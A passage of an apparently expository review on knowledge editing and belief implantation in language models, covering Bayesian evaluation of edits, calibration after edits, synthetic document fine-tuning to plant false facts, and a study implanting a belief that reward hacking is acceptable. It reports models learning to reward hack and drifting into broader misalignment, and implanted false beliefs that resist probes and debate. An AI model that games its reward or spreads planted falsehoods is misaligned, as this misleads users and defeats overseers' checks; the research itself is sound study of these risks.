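Hase and colleagues deliberately added noise to their training data. For each of 100,000 facts, they generated ten plain sentences, at least six of which named the main object, and another ten that called a claim true or false in matching proportions. They also included sentences with "and", "or" and "not", which always had the right label. They trained an 83-million-parameter model, a scaled-down version of Mistral 7B, for about five passes through the 204-million-token corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

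### Calculating the correct probabilities

A Categorical-Dirichlet model, a simple Bayesian model that works by counting, supplies the probabilities that a rational reader of the corpus should have. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object and adds the real ones:

P(o | s, r) = (1 + n(o)) / (K + N).

Here n(o) is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, N is the sum of n(o) over all objects, and K is the number of possible objects.

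An invented example has only three schools. Of ten sentences about Ana's education, eight mention the law school, two the drama school and none the school of architecture. The schools' probabilities are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

The Bayesian model treats an edit request as a batch of further sentences. In their tests, Hase and colleagues used the smallest batch that gives the new object a probability of at least 0.95. For Ana this takes 227 sentences, because (1 + 227) / (13 + 227) = 0.95. This gives the edit a definite credence, which ordinary edit requests lack.

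The probability of an occupation is an average over the schools the person may have attended:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person), where the sum runs over all schools.

The model estimates P(occupation | school) by counting the occupations of everyone linked to that school. If the corpus places someone at Harvard in 80% of sentences and at Yale in 20%, that person's occupation counts 0.8 towards Harvard and 0.2 towards Yale. With invented values for the three schools, the calculation for Ana looks like this:

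| School | Probability before edit | Probability after edit | Chance that a student becomes a lawyer | Chance that a student becomes an architect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Drama | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Architecture | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The probability that Ana is a lawyer should fall from 0.50 to 0.05, and the probability that she is an architect should rise from 0.09 to 0.57. It should not rise to 0.95, because many people who study architecture take other jobs. A model that became certain she was an architect would rank the right answer first but give it too high a probability.

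### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 edits, about half of which contradicted the corpus. They used rank-one LoRA on the second matrix of the feed-forward blocks, a method very similar to ROME. Each edit took 40 gradient steps to raise the probability of the new object. The next table covers edits that also change the correct answer for a related fact. Agreement is the share of cases in which the language model's top answer matches the Bayesian model's. Error is the average absolute difference between the two models' probabilities.

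| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agreement on the related fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Error on the edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Error on the related fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Gap between the probability of a claim and of "True" | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gap between a claim and its negation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The drop from 0.97 to 0.01 happened because the correct answer changed and the model almost never switched to it, not because the model forgot people's occupations. For example, one edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't update her occupation. Over all 5,000 edits, many of which required no such change, agreement on the related fact fell from 0.93 to 0.76. Facts about other people stayed almost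 the same.

The remaining error of 0.04 on the edited fact is about what a model would get if it gave the new object a probability of 1 when the correct value is slightly above 0.95. This is consistent with a training loss that always pushes the probability towards 1.

The gap for "True" compares two of the language model's own probabilities:

|P(object | subject and relation) − P("True" | the whole claim)|.

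This is a generator-validator gap, and it doesn't involve the Bayesian model. If the edited object has a probability close to 1, an average gap of 0.53 means that "True" has an average probability of about 0.47. The model completes the sentence with the new object almost every time, but on average rates the finished sentence about as likely to be false as true. The gap also widened, from 0.33 to 0.54, when the edit corrected a fact that the model had failed to learn from the corpus, so the gap can't be explained entirely by many of the edits being false.

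Editing hardly changed the negation gap, which measures how far the model breaks the coherence norm, or the errors for "and" and "or". But the gap and the errors were already large before any edit, and Hase and colleagues think the model never learned what these words mean. These measures therefore can't show whether editing damages a model's logic.

### How general the result is

A model this small lacks basic logical skills that larger models have, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that edits to a larger model might spread better. They also tested only one editing method. Their formal language has no paraphrases, so they could not use the parts of ROME that rely on varied wording.

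The correct shift also depends on the choice of Bayesian model. Its formula for Ana's occupation uses only her school and what people from each school usually do. The corpus contains about ten sentences about her own occupation, but the formula counts them only towards the general pattern. Another rational reader might give those sentences more weight and conclude that Ana is a lawyer who studied architecture. By that standard, the correct shift would be smaller, and some of the language model's failures to switch would be reasonable. Hase and colleagues mention other possible designs, such as one that lets similar universities share evidence.

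The widening gap between a claim and "True" is more robust because it doesn't depend on any of these choices. It is also the result most relevant to consistency, since the word "True" is the closest this language comes to a stated claim about a proposition. The sentences contain no stated confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a model would state more confidence after an edit.

### Calibration after an edit

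Another test compares an edited model's token probabilities with how often it gives the new answer. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) used this test on three editing methods, ROME, MEND and IKE, in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*. They tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without post-training, on two sets of factual edits. One edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. They measured each edited model on the prompt used for the edit and on a paraphrase. They describe the paraphrase as a test of semantic understanding because the model can't rely on having memorised the words.

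The researchers counted the old answer as correct before the edit and the new one afterwards. An edited model that says DiCaprio is Syrian is therefore scored as correct, although the claim is false. They thus measured the edited model's calibration against the edit rather than the facts.

Besides ECE, they used a miscalibration score that keeps the sign of each difference:

MCS = Σ (size of group / number of answers) × (average confidence of group − accuracy of group).

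Without absolute values, positive and negative gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel across groups, so the score is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Suppose an edit raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.90 and average token confidence from 0.55 to 0.75. The score falls from 0.05 to −0.15, so the model is now underconfident.

Hasegawa and colleagues found this pattern on paraphrased prompts. ROME and IKE raised accuracy in every model, but token confidence usually rose less. ECE tended to improve on the original prompts but often stayed the same or got worse on paraphrases. MEND gave unstable results and sometimes failed to insert the new answer.

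The researchers suggest that an edit succeeds once the new token is far enough ahead of the others, so editing methods don't need to raise its probability further. This explanation fits the results on paraphrases. If an edit gives "Syria" a probability of 0.6 on every paraphrase, greedy decoding always answers "Syria", so accuracy is 1 while confidence is 0.6. The explanation is less convincing for the edited prompt itself, where ROME's loss keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

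Post-trained models were usually more overconfident than their base versions, and ROME and IKE edits partly offset this overconfidence. The average score therefore looks neutral, but a score near 0 can result from groups of answers with large errors in opposite directions.

Hasegawa and colleagues measured only token confidence. If an edit doesn't change a chat model's habit of sounding certain, lower token confidence on paraphrases would make its stated confidence exceed its token confidence by even more. This still needs to be tested.

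### Training on synthetic documents

Both of these studies give the model the new fact as a single short statement. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead trains the model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the new fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared how deeply SDF, prompting and AlphaEdit make a model believe a false claim. They define depth as how closely the implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training.

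They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they split a long description of the false fact into many one-sentence edits. For SDF, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model from mentioning the fact everywhere.

The researchers used three kinds of task to test whether the model used the false fact. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should show when it writes code for a smart oven, describes safety rules for a bakery or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and SDF succeeded on most facts, while AlphaEdit largely failed. Giving AlphaEdit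 more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

The belief seems to spread because the documents are varied. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A test with only questions about the edited fact would have missed the difference.

SDF needed about 20 million tokens for each fact, far more text than AlphaEdit. The description used to generate the documents also spelled out some consequences of the false fact, so the model may have learned these directly from the documents instead of working them out. In the artificial world, by contrast, the edit contained no information about the person's occupation.

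Hase and colleagues' edits probably failed to spread for some reason other than their low rank. Slocum and colleagues found that rank-one updates worked poorly after one pass over the documents but well after ten. So a rank-one change can produce a belief with wide effects, at least in a much larger model, if the training text is varied and the training is long enough.

### Argument, reasoning and internal vectors

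To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or defend its view for four turns against a second model. Prompted models and those edited with AlphaEdit often gave up the claim. SDF models kept most of their false beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade the second model of them.

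Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. It sometimes noted that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. The model rarely changed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning, so the result may reflect how the model reasons as much as the strength of the belief.

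In the last set of tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting and SDF both met this standard for most facts, although prompted models had abandoned the same claims in debate. Passing an ordinary truth probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

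A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, plus 20 facts it already knew. The researchers trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the SDF facts about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. However, a probe can distinguish an implanted fact without the model disbelieving it. For example, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

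### Which facts resist

Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were the hardest to implant. The SDF model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could point out that the law was false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model therefore has a generator-validator gap even though it passes many tests of belief. Invented events and subtler falsehoods, such as Slocum and colleagues' example that children dream in black and white, were easier to implant.

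False beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though more documents helped with the least plausible claims. For one such claim, 80% of answers to open questions fitted the claim when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, but 50% did when they repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which false claims training would successfully implant. Before training, they asked the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, and they measured the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about the claim. The stated rating was a fairly weak predictor of success, while the log-probability reached an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests. The token probabilities therefore contained information, missing from the stated ratings, about how firmly the model held the original belief. The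 size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison used only 24 facts and a coarse rating scale. The comparison also doesn't show whether stated claims and token probabilities agree after training, since the main tests judge written answers and internal vectors.

### Effects on unrelated beliefs

An edit can also spread too far. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether SDF makes a model more willing to believe in things that don't exist. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and calculated

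p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

This has the same form as the final step of the Minimal Assent Connection. Orrenite is a mineral the researchers made up and paired with a real one, olivine. They used 24 such pairs of invented and real things and averaged the results over several wordings. They also tested famous fictional names such as Hogwarts.

| Model | Real things | Famous fiction | Invented things |
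|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| SDF on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.063 | 0.343 |
| One model trained on many facts given in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

After training on a single false fact, the model gave unfamiliar invented names about a one in three probability of being real, up from less than 1%. It still recognised real things and, mostly, famous fiction. The training seems to have made it more accepting of names it didn't know, which questions about the implanted fact would not have revealed. The test measures only token probabilities at a position the researchers chose, with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how often the model would write that orrenite exists if it answered freely.

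The last row of the table comes from Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment. SDF normally requires a new training run for each set of false facts, so they tried to train one model to believe any fact that appears in a marked field of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, each preceded by the field containing its fact. Their belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

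The researchers then looked for signs that the model internally represented the fact as false. They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates vectors from the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the field, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one, so the difference had almost disappeared.

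A low count for a fact doesn't show that the model will defend it. After two objections from the user, the trained model still held the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But how often the model defended a fact was unrelated to the fact's count (a correlation of 0.03). A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, relied on the given fact in about 90% of answers, but at most 20% of answers relied on it without citing the prompt. The model seems mostly to have followed the prompt as an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger reduced mentions of the prompt in the smaller model with reinforcement learning, but they warn that this may only teach a model not to mention its source.

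### What the model learns afterwards

If a model really holds a belief, the belief should also affect what it learns from later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting largely prevents this spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting that belief in the model would also prevent it.

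The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model passed the belief tests. It spoke more favourably of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved more of its own hacks. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, which taught it to hack.

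The implanted belief did not reduce misaligned behaviour. The four runs with the documents had combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs with neither the documents nor a prompt instruction saying that hacking was acceptable scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Adding that instruction still kept the score low. The documents may have strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour, and the model already behaved somewhat worse on one test before it learned to hack.

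Jose and Stastny measured written answers and behaviour, not token probabilities, so their results don't show whether the probabilities would have predicted the failure. The belief was also partly a value judgment, which may work differently from a fact about cakes. They also used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not connected with it. Models that later learned to hack did adopt those views. They conclude that SDF can add a new association that guides later learning, but has trouble overriding an old one, even when the model's answers suggest that it has succeeded.
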